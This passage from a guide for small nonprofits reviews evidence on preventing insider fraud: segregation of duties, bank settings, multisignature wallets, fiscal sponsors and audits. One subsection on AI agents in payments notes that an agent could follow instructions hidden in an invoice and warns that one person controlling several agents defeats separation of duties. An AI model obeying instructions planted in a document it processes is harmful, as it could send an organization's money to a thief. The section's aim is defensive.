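| Board receives Form 990 before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Municipal bond debt | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes, but see below |
| Restricted donations | 40% | 51% | Yes, weakly |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | No |
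| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | No |
| No family or business ties among key people | 77% | 81% | No |
| Independent board members (average share) | 81% | 84% | No |

Each of the last four measures was associated with fewer diversions when the researchers tested it separately, but not when they tested all eleven together. Those four may still help. Charities with an audit committee nearly always have an audit too, so it's hard to tell from the regression which of the two matters.

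The tax form counts management as outsourced only when an outside party makes significant decisions, such as hiring staff or planning the budget. So the result for in-house management doesn't give a small nonprofit a reason to avoid an outside payroll service or bookkeeper.

Harris and colleagues report that bond debt and government grants each went with a 38% lower likelihood of a diversion, and that an audit and in-house management each went with about 35%. These percentages seem to be the raw regression coefficients (0.379, 0.377, 0.350 and 0.342) with the decimal point moved. A coefficient needs converting before it says anything about risk, and the conversion depends on the type of regression. The paper calls its model a probit in one place and a logistic regression in another. For a logistic regression, the result for audits works out as

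e^(−0.350) ≈ 0.70

which means that the odds of a diversion were about 30% lower at audited charities. For a probit, they would be roughly 43% lower. The link is fairly large in either case, but the published 35% is not an exact measure of it.

The result for government grants is much less reassuring than it looks. Before adjustment, charities with diversions were *more* likely to have such grants. The sign changed because the regression also adjusts for how many kinds of revenue a charity has, out of donations, government grants and program fees. Each extra kind went with more diversions, with a coefficient of 0.791. A charity that wins its first government grant adds a kind of revenue at the same time, so the combined change is

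0.791 − 0.377 = +0.414

The model therefore predicts more diversions at a charity that adds a government grant to its other income. The 38% figure applies only if the grant replaces another kind of revenue.

Some of the other results are fragile. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a link in the direction they predicted. With the more common two-tailed test, the link with restricted donations would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The link with audits also lost significance when they looked only at 2008 and 2009, although that left fewer than half of the pairs.

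### What self-reported diversions leave out

This comparison also omits thefts that a charity never found or never reported. Harris and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because a charity with good governance should be better at finding and reporting thefts, which would make it look worse on the form than it really is. If audits are still associated with fewer reported diversions, the true difference could be larger.

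That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a charity can also hide a diversion by ticking "no". Archambeault, Webber and Greenlee built a database of 115 nonprofit frauds for *Fraud and Corruption in U.S. Nonprofit Entities* (2015), which is the source of the figure that 10% of cases were never properly reported on the tax return. If charities with auditors and image-conscious boards are the most tempted to leave out a theft, they would look safer than they are.

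A charity can report that it has a conflict-of-interest policy even if nobody reads it. The governance answers also come from the same return as the diversion, so it isn't clear which came first. A charity might have adopted a policy because of the theft, which would hide the policy's benefit, or skipped the audit because the money was gone, which would exaggerate the benefit of audits. Only half of the charities blamed an insider, so the results concern theft and misuse in general.

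Harris and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and they advise charities to weigh the cost of each measure. The absolute benefit could be small. With about one disclosed diversion per 1,000 charities a year, a 35% reduction would prevent about one disclosed diversion a year for every 2,900 charities that added an audit. The true number of thefts is higher, so the benefit is probably larger, by an unknown amount.

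### Do hotlines reduce losses?

In *Determinants of fraud losses in nonprofit organizations* (2008), Holtfreter studied why some frauds cost more than others. As in ACFE's 2026 comparison, every organization in her 128 cases had experienced a fraud. She looked at background checks, internal audits, external audits and anonymous hotlines, adjusting for characteristics of the offender and the organization. According to Harris and colleagues, only the hotline was consistently related to smaller losses.

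This is consistent with their own finding on audits, because an audit might deter people from stealing without much changing how much a determined thief takes. A sample of 128 is also small enough to miss a real effect.

The hotline result is harder to reconcile with the lack of any separate link for whistleblower policies. The whole explanation may be that a written policy is different from a phone number people actually use. Hotlines could also bring more small frauds to light, and neither Holtfreter's regression nor ACFE's medians can correct for that.

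Still, a hotline could plausibly help. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees provided 55% of the tips. Customers and vendors provided another 32%, and they could report a problem even at a nonprofit with too few staff for an employee's report to stay anonymous.

### Experiments on monitoring employees

Studies of employers that changed how closely they monitored their staff are better at separating cause from effect. In the first, Nagin and colleagues (2002) ran a field experiment at call centers whose workers could report donations that nobody had made. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) reports that a higher risk of an audit led some of the workers to fabricate fewer donations. Because the researchers varied the risk deliberately, differences in how well the call centers were run are unlikely to explain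 the drop. Only some workers responded, however, so monitoring evidently doesn't deter everyone.

Pierce and colleagues studied theft by waiters and bartenders at 392 restaurants in five American chains. In the most common scheme, a customer pays for a drink, and the server moves the drink to the bill of another table that has ordered the same thing. The server reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference.

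The restaurants adopted software that searched sales records for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers could measure thefts that happened before the reports began.

The vendor installed the software on different dates, following its installation team's schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. The rollout was not random, but the dates had little relation to earlier theft or sales. The researchers also repeated the analysis with false installation dates 60 times for each outcome and found a significant result at most twice.

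Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The drop grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although the researchers could follow fewer restaurants for that long. Total sales rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, which is more than 100 times the fall in identified theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, but the software may also have stopped a lot of theft that its criteria were too strict to flag.

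Most of the improvement came from servers who stayed, because theft by the same servers over time fell by about as much as theft across the restaurants as a whole. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but they were not especially likely to leave in the two weeks after a report named them, so managers were probably not firing them. Several managers said they were reluctant to fire servers, partly because training replacements is expensive. Some told the staff about the new software instead.

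The study counted only theft that the software detected, so a server who learned what it looked for could have switched to an undetected method, such as taking food home. The restaurants also began to receive productivity rankings of their servers when the monitoring started. Those rankings are unlikely to explain the whole result, because they left out bartenders, whose sales also rose.

### How far do these results transfer?

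Staff at a small nonprofit would probably also steal less if they knew someone was checking, but the size of the effect would probably differ from that in the restaurants. The restaurants averaged about 15 servers and $108 of identified theft a week, or roughly $7 per server, while the median fraud in ACFE's survey cost $104,000. Someone who takes a few dollars when it's easy may respond to a warning differently from a bookkeeper who has been stealing for three years to cover gambling debts.

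The servers also had a supervisor who could read the reports. At a five-person research group, the operations manager might be the only person who looks at the payment records. Software won't deter the operations manager from fraud if that manager is the one who receives its alerts, so the alerts or bank statements have to go to someone else, such as the director or the treasurer. If the director can also make payments, the treasurer is the better choice.

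The rise in sales has no obvious equivalent at a charity, where staff don't work for tips. But the published version, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), considers explanations that could apply more widely, including that honest staff work harder when they think the workplace is fair, and that the software made people feel managers were paying more attention in general.

The cheapest way for a nonprofit to deter fraud may be to tell everyone about its checks. A treasurer who reads the bank statement every month can catch a theft, but these reviews deter people only if they know about them.

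### Which controls have the strongest evidence?

The table ranks the controls by the strength of the evidence that they reduce theft or losses, strongest first. The ranking is a judgment because the studies measured different things.

| Control | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else checks transactions, and staff know it | Call-center experiment, restaurant rollout, and the two largest differences in ACFE's table | The workplaces were very different from a small nonprofit |
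| Independent audit | Fewer diversions in Harris and colleagues' study, and lower losses in ACFE's survey | Better-run charities may be more likely to have audits |
| Hotline or another way to report suspicions | Lower losses in Holtfreter's study, and the large share of frauds that tips expose | Hotlines also bring in small cases, and whistleblower policies showed no separate link |
| In-house management, board review of Form 990, conflict-of-interest policy | Fewer diversions in Harris and colleagues' study | One study, which can't show causation |
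| Surprise audits, job rotation or mandatory vacation | Large differences in ACFE's table | Nothing beyond that comparison |
| Segregation of duties | Examiners' opinions and case histories | No study compares organizations with and without it |
| Code of conduct, audit committee, background checks | Mixed or weak | Hard to separate from other controls |

We rank checking transactions above audits because the evidence for it comes from an experiment and a staggered rollout, which are better at showing cause and effect. Audits could rank first instead, because the evidence for them comes from charities and Harris and colleagues measured actual disclosures of theft. Other researchers have looked for a causal effect of audits, and their findings could change the order.

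Background checks rank near the bottom partly because so many thieves pass them. In ACFE's survey, employers had checked 64% of the perpetrators before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying, so about 56% of all perpetrators had a clean check. But the survey doesn't include people who weren't hired because of a check, and in the other 12% of checks, the employer found a warning sign and hired the person anyway.

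Segregation of duties ranks low because researchers have hardly studied it. Form 990 has no question about who pays the bills and who reconciles the bank account, so Harris and colleagues couldn't include this control.

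## How can three or four people divide financial duties?

A team of three or four can divide its financial duties so that whoever can move money neither approves bills nor keeps the books. That usually takes two people from outside the staff: a bookkeeper who can't pay anyone, and a board treasurer who can see the bank account but can't move money out of it. The division works best against a thief who acts alone, because two people who steal together can get around much of it.

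### Which pairs of duties are dangerous?

Authorizing payments, moving money, recording transactions and reconciling the records with the bank can be paired in six ways. The table shows what one person holding both duties in each pair could do. The danger ratings are judgments and apply to outgoing payments.

| Duties in one person's hands | What that person could do | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Moving money and recording | Pay themselves and enter the payment as rent or research costs | Very high |
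| Moving money and authorizing | Approve a fake contractor's bill and pay it | Very high |
| Moving money and reconciling | Pay themselves and mark the payment as matched | High |
| Authorizing and recording | Approve a false bill and charge it to a budget line with room to spare, if someone else pays it | Moderate |
| Authorizing and reconciling | Approve a false bill and later confirm that the payment was proper, if someone else pays it | Moderate |
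| Recording and reconciling | Hide mistakes or a colleague's theft, but not take money | Lower |

The three worst pairs all include moving money because a thief has to get the money out of the account. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments, strongly advises against letting the person who processes bills also authorize payments or have access to the checks. It has no equally strong warning against having the same person process bills and reconcile the account, but it suggests extra safeguards, such as having an outsider occasionally redo the whole reconciliation.

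Adding payees is in effect a fifth duty. Someone who processes bills and also controls the list of payees can invent a vendor, or replace a real vendor's bank details with their own. Replaced bank details are harder to spot in the books because the vendor's name is genuine. The organization usually discovers the fraud when the vendor complains about an unpaid bill.

With three people, at least one must take two of the four main duties. Recording and reconciling is the least bad combination, as long as that person can't pay anyone and somebody else reads the bank's own statement.

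Two people can't safely divide the duties on their own. If a researcher only moves money and the director does everything else, the director can approve a fake bill, have the researcher pay it and then hide the payment in the books. If they take two duties each, whoever moves money also has a way to justify or hide a theft. Very small organizations therefore need help from outside the staff.

### Who does what with two, four or twelve staff?

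Official advice differs on how much one person may do. In the Washington guide's example for an office with one finance clerk, the clerk processes invoices, prepares checks and reconciles the bank account. An overseer from outside the office approves the invoices, signs and mails the checks, and watches the account online. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Financial Control Recommendations for Small Nonprofits* is stricter. It calls for one person to approve a payment and another to make it, and for someone who does not issue or sign checks to reconcile the account.

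The assignments below mostly follow Oregon's rules. They are designed for an organization that pays electronically and has an outside bookkeeper and a board treasurer, both with read-only access to the bank account.

| Job | Two staff | Four staff | Twelve staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the bill | Outside bookkeeper | Outside bookkeeper | Operations associate |
| Approves the bill | Director | Director | Head of the team that ordered the work |
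| Releases the payment | Researcher | Operations manager | Operations manager |
| Gives a second release above a limit | Director | Researcher | Director |
| Reconciles the account | Outside bookkeeper | Outside bookkeeper | Outside bookkeeper |
| Reads the bank's own statement | Board treasurer | Board treasurer | Board treasurer |
| Controls user permissions | Another board member | Another board member | Engineer with no finance duties |

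Suppose a contractor sends the four-person group a $4,000 bill for labeling data. The bookkeeper enters it in the accounting software and attaches the contract. The director confirms with the researcher who ordered the work that it was delivered, then approves the bill. The operations manager sets up the payment at the bank. Because the payment is above the limit, the bank holds it until a researcher releases it. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper matches every payment, including the payee's name, to an approved bill. The treasurer logs in separately, reads the list of payees and asks about any unfamiliar name.

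An operations manager who invents a contractor now has to get the false bill past the director. If the manager skips the bill and sends a small payment directly, the bookkeeper will find a payment with nothing to support it. A bookkeeper who invents a contractor also has to get the bill past the director, and can't send the money. The arrangement protects less well against fraud by the director, because the others may simply trust the director's approval. If the treasurer sees a name they don't know, they should therefore ask the person who supposedly received the work as well as the director who approved the bill.

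With two staff, the researcher works for the director and might release any payment the director approves, so most of the protection comes from the bookkeeper and the treasurer. With twelve staff, four different people do the four main jobs. The operations associate may still report to the operations manager, who could tell the associate to enter a false bill, so it's important that the team that ordered the work approves the bill.

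The treasurer is the right person to read the bank statement only if they don't also pay the bills, as treasurers do in many volunteer-run charities. The British charity Stewardship, summarizing advice from the charity regulator for England and Wales, writes that a trustee other than the treasurer should be able to log in and review transactions. Blue Avocado recommends that in an office where one person does everything, a board member review the bank statement before that person gets it. A commenter on its guide estimates that a quick review takes about ten minutes a month with practice.

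Reading a statement and reconciling it are different tasks, but neither helps much if the person doing it only checks that the totals agree. Meals on Wheels America's *Internal controls for small and med organizations*, a talk for nonprofits, lists reconciliation by someone other than the bookkeeper among "controls that don't work". It makes an exception if that person confirms that somebody authorized each payment.

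Payroll duties should be divided the same way, since pay is most of a research group's budget. In the four-person group, the director can set salaries, the bookkeeper can prepare the payroll, and the operations manager can release it. The treasurer then compares the payroll provider's report with the signed contracts. Oregon advises that when an employee reviews the payroll, a board member should check that employee's pay.

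These arrangements tend to fail when someone is absent. If the operations manager goes on leave and the director borrows their login, the director can both approve and pay bills. The Washington guide warns against giving people full access just in case they need to cover for a colleague. A small group can instead name a backup who doesn't approve bills, such as another researcher, and turn on that person's access only during the absence.

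The division of duties also has to change as the group grows. The Charity Commission's main guidance on the subject, *Internal financial controls for charities*, calls for a review of controls at least once a year and around any significant change, such as an increase in funding. A group that doubles its staff after a large grant probably needs to reassign its financial duties.

### Which settings enforce the division?

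A written policy requiring two people to approve large payments does little unless the bank's system blocks each payment until both have approved it. Blue Avocado warns that banks don't enforce two-signature rules on checks and that a nonprofit can't hold the bank liable for paying a check with only one signature. Online banking systems can require two people to authorize each transaction, and the regulator's *Checklist Internal financial control for charities* (2023) asks whether the charity's system does.

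Two-person release fails if one person has both passwords or the phone that receives both security codes. It also covers only the kinds of payment the bank applies it to, so a thief might still write a check or link the account to a payment app that withdraws money by direct debit. A group that never writes checks can ask the bank to refuse them, and many banks can block debits from companies the customer hasn't approved. For a group that needs checks, the Washington guide suggests a bank service called Positive Pay, which compares each check with a list the organization has sent and flags those that don't match.

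The threshold above which two people must release a payment should be lower than a typical theft. In Dallas, Keehn stayed below his charity's $10,000 threshold for years, and the average transfer in Fresno was about $6,000. Payments to the fictitious contractor in the earlier example were $3,000 a month. A $1,000 threshold would have required a second person for nearly all such payments.

But a limit on each payment is not enough, because someone who can send $1,000 alone could do so every working day and take about $21,000 in a month. If the bank also caps the total each person can send alone at $2,000 a month, a thief can take only about $2,000 this way before the treasurer reads the next statement. The Washington guide also recommends that the bank limit how much each person can wire.

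Lower limits take more time to administer, and a rule that stops a researcher from buying a $20 subscription encourages people to work around it. Jain argues more broadly in *When Accountability Overreaches* that controls should fit a small nonprofit's size, risk and capacity, and that excessive oversight can displace its real work. For a five-person group with a few dozen bills a month, requiring a second person to release each payment above $1,000 seems proportionate, since each release takes a minute or two.

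Cards are better for small purchases, if each has its own limit. A group can give a researcher a card with a $500 monthly limit for software, and use a separate card that only the cloud provider can charge. The Oregon Department of Justice advises limiting the number of cardholders and having someone without a card review the statements every month. It says some banks can automatically alert the reviewer to attempted or actual misuse, which it considers especially valuable for small organizations.

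Someone other than the person who handles the bill should verify any change to a payee's bank details. When an email asks the group to send a vendor's payments to a new account, this second person should call the vendor at the number in the original contract, because a number in the email could belong to a thief. The call protects against outside scammers as well as insiders. Accounting software can often list every change to vendor records, and the treasurer can read that list along with the bank statement.

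Administrator rights matter most because an administrator can undo the other settings. An operations manager who administers the online banking could raise their own limit, or create a login for a fictitious colleague and use it to give the second release. The Washington guide suggests having an IT specialist with no finance duties, a board member with relevant skills, or an outside expert set user permissions. Stewardship reports that the British regulator also wants two people to authorize any change to the bank mandate, the document that names who can operate the account. The bank's alerts about new users and higher limits should go to the treasurer.

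Some accounting software has only one level of access, so anyone who can see the books can also change them. In that case, the Washington guide recommends detective checks, such as regularly reviewing changes. A nonprofit with simple needs may find it easier to switch software.

### Donated cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency needs separate rules because there may be no bank to hold a suspicious payment. Whoever has the private key, a secret number that authorizes transfers, can usually move the money immediately and irreversibly. *Internal financial controls*, a set of slides on the British regulator's guidance, also cites volatile prices and a lack of regulatory protection.

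The simplest control is to sell donated cryptocurrency soon after it arrives and send the proceeds to the organization's bank account, where the usual checks apply. The exchange account also needs two-person release and should allow withdrawals only to that bank account.

An organization that keeps the cryptocurrency can use a multi-signature wallet, which requires several keys to approve each transfer. In a "2-of-3" wallet, three people hold one key each, and any two of them can move the money. No single keyholder can steal it, and losing one key doesn't lock the organization out. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing access to the money is then:

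- One key: 5%
- 2-of-2: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%
- 2-of-3: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Compared with a single-key wallet, a 2-of-2 wallet protects against theft but doubles the risk of a lockout, while a 2-of-3 wallet reduces both risks. This holds only if different people control the keys. If the operations manager sets up all three and keeps copies, or stores them in one shared password manager, one person can still move the funds alone. Each person should create their own key on their own device.

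In the four-person group, the operations manager, a researcher and a board member other than the treasurer could hold the keys. The treasurer can check the balance without a key, because most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger. But the ledger shows addresses rather than names, so the treasurer also needs the paperwork behind each transfer.

### Can an AI agent be the second person?

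AI agents can enter bills, match them to bank transactions and prepare payments. Having one agent approve bills and another pay them doesn't separate the duties if one person can change both agents' instructions. An operations manager with that access can tell one agent to approve a bill from a fake contractor and the other to pay it.

GAO's 2025 standards, which concern federal computer systems in general, call for separating duties so that no individual can control all the critical stages of a process or override automated ones. A small nonprofit can apply this principle by checking whether any one person could get money out by changing what the agent does. If so, the agent's jobs should count as that person's in the table of duties.

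An AI agent is more useful for reviewing payments than for approving them. With read-only access, it could check every payment each night and list new payees, duplicate invoices, and vendors whose bank details match an employee's. The list should go straight to the treasurer, and someone who doesn't handle payments should control the agent's instructions. This would help a treasurer who has only an hour a month. But the agent can't easily tell from a convincing invoice alone whether a contractor did the work, so the treasurer still has to ask a colleague.

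GAO notes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. That is a good reason to let software enforce a fixed rule, such as a payment limit, but a weaker reason to let an AI agent use its judgment about payments, since it might misread a bill or follow instructions hidden in one. If an agent prepares payments, it should have its own login so that the records show what it did, and a person should release the money.

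### How well does joint approval work?

Joint approval makes it harder for one person to steal, but it offers much less protection when both approvers gain from the theft. In ACFE's 2026 survey, 51% of frauds had one perpetrator, 18% had two and 31% had three or more. The median loss with three or more perpetrators was $324,000, almost six times the median with one.

The 49% of cases with at least two perpetrators doesn't mean that joint approval fails half the time, because if joint approval stops many people who would have stolen alone, collusion will make up a larger share of the frauds that remain. The share also varies by region and was only 33% in the United States and Canada. ACFE also gives a breakdown by type of organization, but the percentages are identical to each type's share of all cases, so we can learn little from them about collusion at nonprofits.

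An employee who commits fraud may work with a vendor instead of a colleague. Vendors made up 29% of the accomplices in ACFE's data. If the vendor inflates its bills, comparing the price with another quote would help more than requiring a third signature.

Several laboratory experiments have tested the "four-eyes principle", the rule that two people must agree to a decision. The results are not encouraging. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds of a bribery game with the same partners for small sums of real money. A briber could offer money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favor. The favor helped the briber but cost outsiders more than the two players gained.

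In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice applied, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received as much as a single official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. If the two had decided independently at the single official's rate, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). Schikora concludes that pairs were better at learning which choices were profitable over repeated rounds, and that arguments about profit outweighed concern for others.

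Communication may be part of the reason. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of officials who could chat for 30 seconds with pairs who couldn't. In both groups, about half of the individual officials accepted bribes. Without the chat, both officials accepted the bribe 25% of the time, which is what two independent decisions would produce (0.5 × 0.5). With the chat, both accepted 41% of the time. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a student seminar paper whose 177 participants played for snacks.

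*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead tested a rule that two people must agree before *offering* a bribe. The rule had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. According to Horten, the two bribers couldn't communicate, which fits her explanation. But the experiments differ in other ways, so communication may not account for the difference in results.

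Pairs can also be dishonest when nobody bribes them. In an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi, two people rolled dice in private and earned money whenever they reported the same number. Chance would produce an average of 3.33 matches in 20 rounds, but the pairs reported an average of 16.3, according to Pacific Standard's *When Cooperation Leads to Corruption*.

These games probably overstate the danger at a nonprofit. In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined 123 results covering 10,923 participants. They found more joint dishonesty in laboratories than in the field, and more when it did not harm third parties, whereas stealing from a charity does harm them. A real thief also has to reveal the plan to a colleague, who might report it, while Schikora's officials had nobody to report to and shared in the bribe automatically.

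In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when participants faced an outside "Monitor" who might detect, report and penalize it. This role is closer to the treasurer's than to a second approver's. All of these games concern bribery or lying, not embezzlement, but together they suggest that a small nonprofit should not rely only on two colleagues who sit next to each other, and that someone who takes no part in the payments should also read the records.

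A more ordinary problem is that the second person approves without looking. Even careless approval can stop a repeated theft, though. Suppose the researcher in the four-person group really checks only one payment in five, chosen at random, and any real check exposes the fake contractor. The chance that 14 monthly payments all get through is

0.8^14 ≈ 4%

On average, four payments totaling $12,000 would go out before the researcher caught one. But if the researcher never checks familiar payees, a fake contractor who gets through the first few months may go undetected for years.

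### Is a fiscal sponsor a good substitute?

A fiscal sponsor can provide the finance staff that a very small project lacks, but the project then depends on the sponsor's controls. The project's leader typically requests a payment, and the sponsor's staff check the paperwork, send the money, record it and reconcile the account, so the leader doesn't need access to the bank account. This arrangement is less useful against a fake contractor, because a sponsor with many projects may not know whether a particular piece of research happened. The sponsor could ask a second member of the project to confirm that it did.

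For example, the Marcus Foster Education Institute acted as sponsor for Artist As First Responder, a small California arts group. KQED reported that the institute handled the group's accounting and administration for a fee and paid the group's staff as employees. The institute had to keep the group's money separate from its own operating budget.

Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle. At an illustrative 10%, a project with $1 million a year would pay $100,000 annually, more than the median loss in nonprofit fraud cases in ACFE's survey. The fee is hard to justify as fraud prevention alone, but it may still be worthwhile for payroll, tax filings and the use of the sponsor's charitable status, especially for a project with two staff and a much smaller budget.

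The greatest danger is that the sponsor itself runs out of money. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a sponsor in Philadelphia, lost more than $400,000, according to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that its projects had noticed overdue invoices, payroll problems and patchy communication before the loss became public. One project leader had to launch emergency fundraisers because she couldn't access the money she had already raised. The federation announced in November 2025 that it would close the sponsorship program at the end of the year and said it had often worked "beyond our capacity". The founder of one project told WHYY that people had laid off staff and had to move.

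The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the nonprofit Social Impact Commons recommended a rescue plan modeled on one in San Francisco, where local funders raised millions of dollars for the projects of another collapsed sponsor. Projects would receive relief equal or proportional to their losses. But the federation's chief executive couldn't tell WHYY when the money would arrive. The Inquirer also reported that a sponsor in California faced a federal class action after several nonprofits accused it of withholding their funds.

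A fiscal sponsor can fail without anyone stealing for personal gain. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2025), a slide deck by the lawyer Gene Takagi, lists ways to "tank your organization", including using project funds to cover operating costs and relying too heavily on public grants. Governments often pay these grants only after the work is done, so a sponsor may be tempted to borrow from one project to pay another's bills.

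Theft can worsen a sponsor's shortfall. The International Humanities Center, which sponsored more than 200 projects, collapsed without passing on more than $1 million in donations meant for them. It had probably spent much of the money on its own earlier obligations, and a staff member allegedly embezzled a further six-figure sum, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme*. The center also kept the projects' books, so a healthy balance on a project's report did not prove that the cash existed.

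A project should ask a possible sponsor for its recent audited accounts and check whether its cash covers everything it owes to projects. It should also keep its own record of income and spending, and ask questions as soon as a payment is late. Funders can limit losses by paying in installments. If a $1 million grant arrives in four equal payments and the project spends each before the next arrives, the sponsor never holds more than $250,000 of it.

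## Does an independent audit prevent or detect fraud?

An independent audit probably prevents some insider fraud, but auditors rarely discover it. They test a sample of the year's payments after the year is over and look for errors large enough to mislead someone who reads the accounts. A steady theft can stay below that size for years. Many nonprofits with budgets of $1 million or $2 million still need an audit, usually because a law or a funder requires one.

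### What does an auditor do?

An auditor begins by working out where the accounts could be badly wrong. This usually means reading the board's minutes, asking staff how bills get paid, and noting who can carry out each step. At a small research group, the risks might include a grant recorded in the wrong year, a restricted grant spent on a purpose it doesn't cover, or an operations manager who pays the bills with little supervision. The auditor then tests the riskiest areas most heavily.

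Auditors do most of their testing on samples. For each payment in the sample, the auditor asks for the invoice, the approval and proof that the money went to the right place. The auditor can also confirm balances with outsiders, by asking the bank how much was in the account on the last day of the year, or a foundation how much of its grant it has yet to pay.

A bank confirmation works well against a bookkeeper who steals $50,000 and alters the bank statement to hide the gap. It doesn't work if the bookkeeper records the $50,000 as research costs, because the balance in the books then matches the balance at the bank.

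American auditing standards require the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Management and the board remain mainly responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, but the auditor must ask managers about any fraud they know of or suspect. Because executives at any organization can override controls, the auditor must also test every client's accounting entries for signs of manipulation, however honest the director seems. A revised international standard on fraud, ISA 240, applies to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2026. It requires more of auditors but keeps the focus on material misstatement.

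Auditors can't rely on clients to report the fraud they discover. In ACFE's 2026 survey, victims told their external auditor about a fraud they had discovered in only 9% of cases.

For a small nonprofit, the most useful product of an audit may be the management letter, in which the auditor lists weaknesses in the organization's controls. *Nonprofit Audit Findings*, an accounting firm's guide, explains that managers can add their plans for fixing the problems before the final version goes to the board. The auditor also writes a governance letter describing any difficulties during the audit and confirming whether staff supplied all the documents. The auditor might report a missing batch of invoices there even without learning why it is missing.

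The letter only helps if someone acts on it. According to its later director, the Singularity Institute ignored its accountant's recommendations in the years around the 2009 theft from the organization.

### How large must a theft be to count?

Auditors often set materiality as a percentage of revenue or spending. Suppose a nonprofit spends $2 million a year and its auditor uses 1%, or $20,000. An operations manager who pays a fictitious contractor $1,500 a month takes

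12 × $1,500 = $18,000

in a year, which is below the line. The next year's audit applies the threshold to a new set of accounts, so the theft could continue at the same rate. After five years the nonprofit would have lost $90,000 without a material misstatement in any single year.

In practice, auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, to reduce the chance that small errors they miss add up to a large one. If this auditor used $15,000, the total stolen would exceed it in the eleventh month. But the auditor would still see only a series of $1,500 bills, each a tenth of that amount.

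An auditor can find a theft below the line by luck. Suppose the nonprofit makes 600 payments a year outside payroll, and the auditor picks 40 of them at random. The chance that at least one of the 12 false payments is in the sample is about 57%. The thief has supplied an invoice for each payment, though, and the auditor may accept it. If the auditor sees through a false invoice one time in five, the chance of discovery in a year is only about

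1 − (1 − 40/600 × 0.2)^12 ≈ 15%

These numbers are invented. Real auditors also look for unusually large or odd payments, but that doesn't help much here because a regular $1,500 bill for data labeling is neither. An auditor who catches one false invoice should take it seriously despite its size, because a manager who forged it may have lied about other things.

An audit can also come long after a fraud begins. If the fake contractor's first bill arrives in January and the auditor starts work in April of the next year, the thief could have collected 15 monthly payments, or $22,500, by then.

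### How many frauds do auditors discover?

External auditors were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey, even though 83% of the victim organizations had external audits of their financial statements. Internal auditors, whom a small nonprofit is unlikely to employ, found 15%. Managers found 13% by reviewing records, and routine account reconciliations exposed another 5%.

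The frauds that external auditors did find were large. The median loss was $334,000 in the 37 cases for which ACFE gives a detailed breakdown, although a chart in the same report gives $375,000. The median for all frauds was $104,000, and three-quarters of the cases that auditors found cost at least that much. These cases had also lasted longer, a median of 18 months compared with 12 for all frauds.

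This is what you'd expect from auditors who visit once a year and look for large errors. Colleagues, managers and customers probably notice many of the smaller thefts first, which leaves the auditor with those nobody else caught, so the finding doesn't mean that having an auditor makes thefts bigger.

The 2% figure, like the rest of the survey, leaves out thefts that controls prevented. To measure deterrence, researchers need to compare similar organizations that face different chances of an audit.

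### Do audits improve how charities are run?

The best causal evidence on American nonprofits comes from *The Effect of Financial Audits on Governance Practices* (Duguay, 2024). Many states require an audit only above a certain revenue, so the study compares organizations just above these thresholds with those just below, a method called regression discontinuity. A charity with $505,000 in revenue should closely resemble one with $495,000. If the threshold is $500,000 and charities just above it are much more likely to have an audit, any sudden difference between the two groups probably comes from the audit.

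Duguay found that audits caused charities to adopt conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, and to have a committee formally approve the chief executive's pay. Nepotism and the pay gap between the chief executive and other employees both fell. The effects were stronger at charities that already had an independent board or where an audit committee oversaw the audit.

The fall in nepotism matters more than the new policies because it is a change in behavior and removes one possible way to commit fraud like the payroll scheme at the Michigan preschool nonprofit. But employing a relative isn't theft, and Duguay didn't measure theft.

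A regression discontinuity also depends on organizations not choosing which side of the line they are on, and some charities clearly do choose.

### Charities that stay just below the line

St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, studied New York when its rules were the strictest in the country. Before July 2014, a charity that solicited donations there needed an accountant's review once its revenue passed $100,000 and a full audit once it passed $250,000. St.Clair found more charities just below each threshold, and fewer just above it, than a smooth distribution would have, which is the pattern expected if charities respond to the thresholds. Charities in other states showed no such pattern at those amounts.

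By his preferred estimates, the average charity near the lower line reported about $1,300 less revenue than it otherwise would have, and the average charity near the upper line about $1,400 less. They may have turned money away or failed to report it, but they don't seem to have postponed it, because charities just below the lines didn't grow unusually fast the following year.

The averages are small compared with the price of an audit, probably because most charities near an audit threshold don't react to it. Many need audited accounts for a grantmaker anyway, so staying below the threshold wouldn't save them money.

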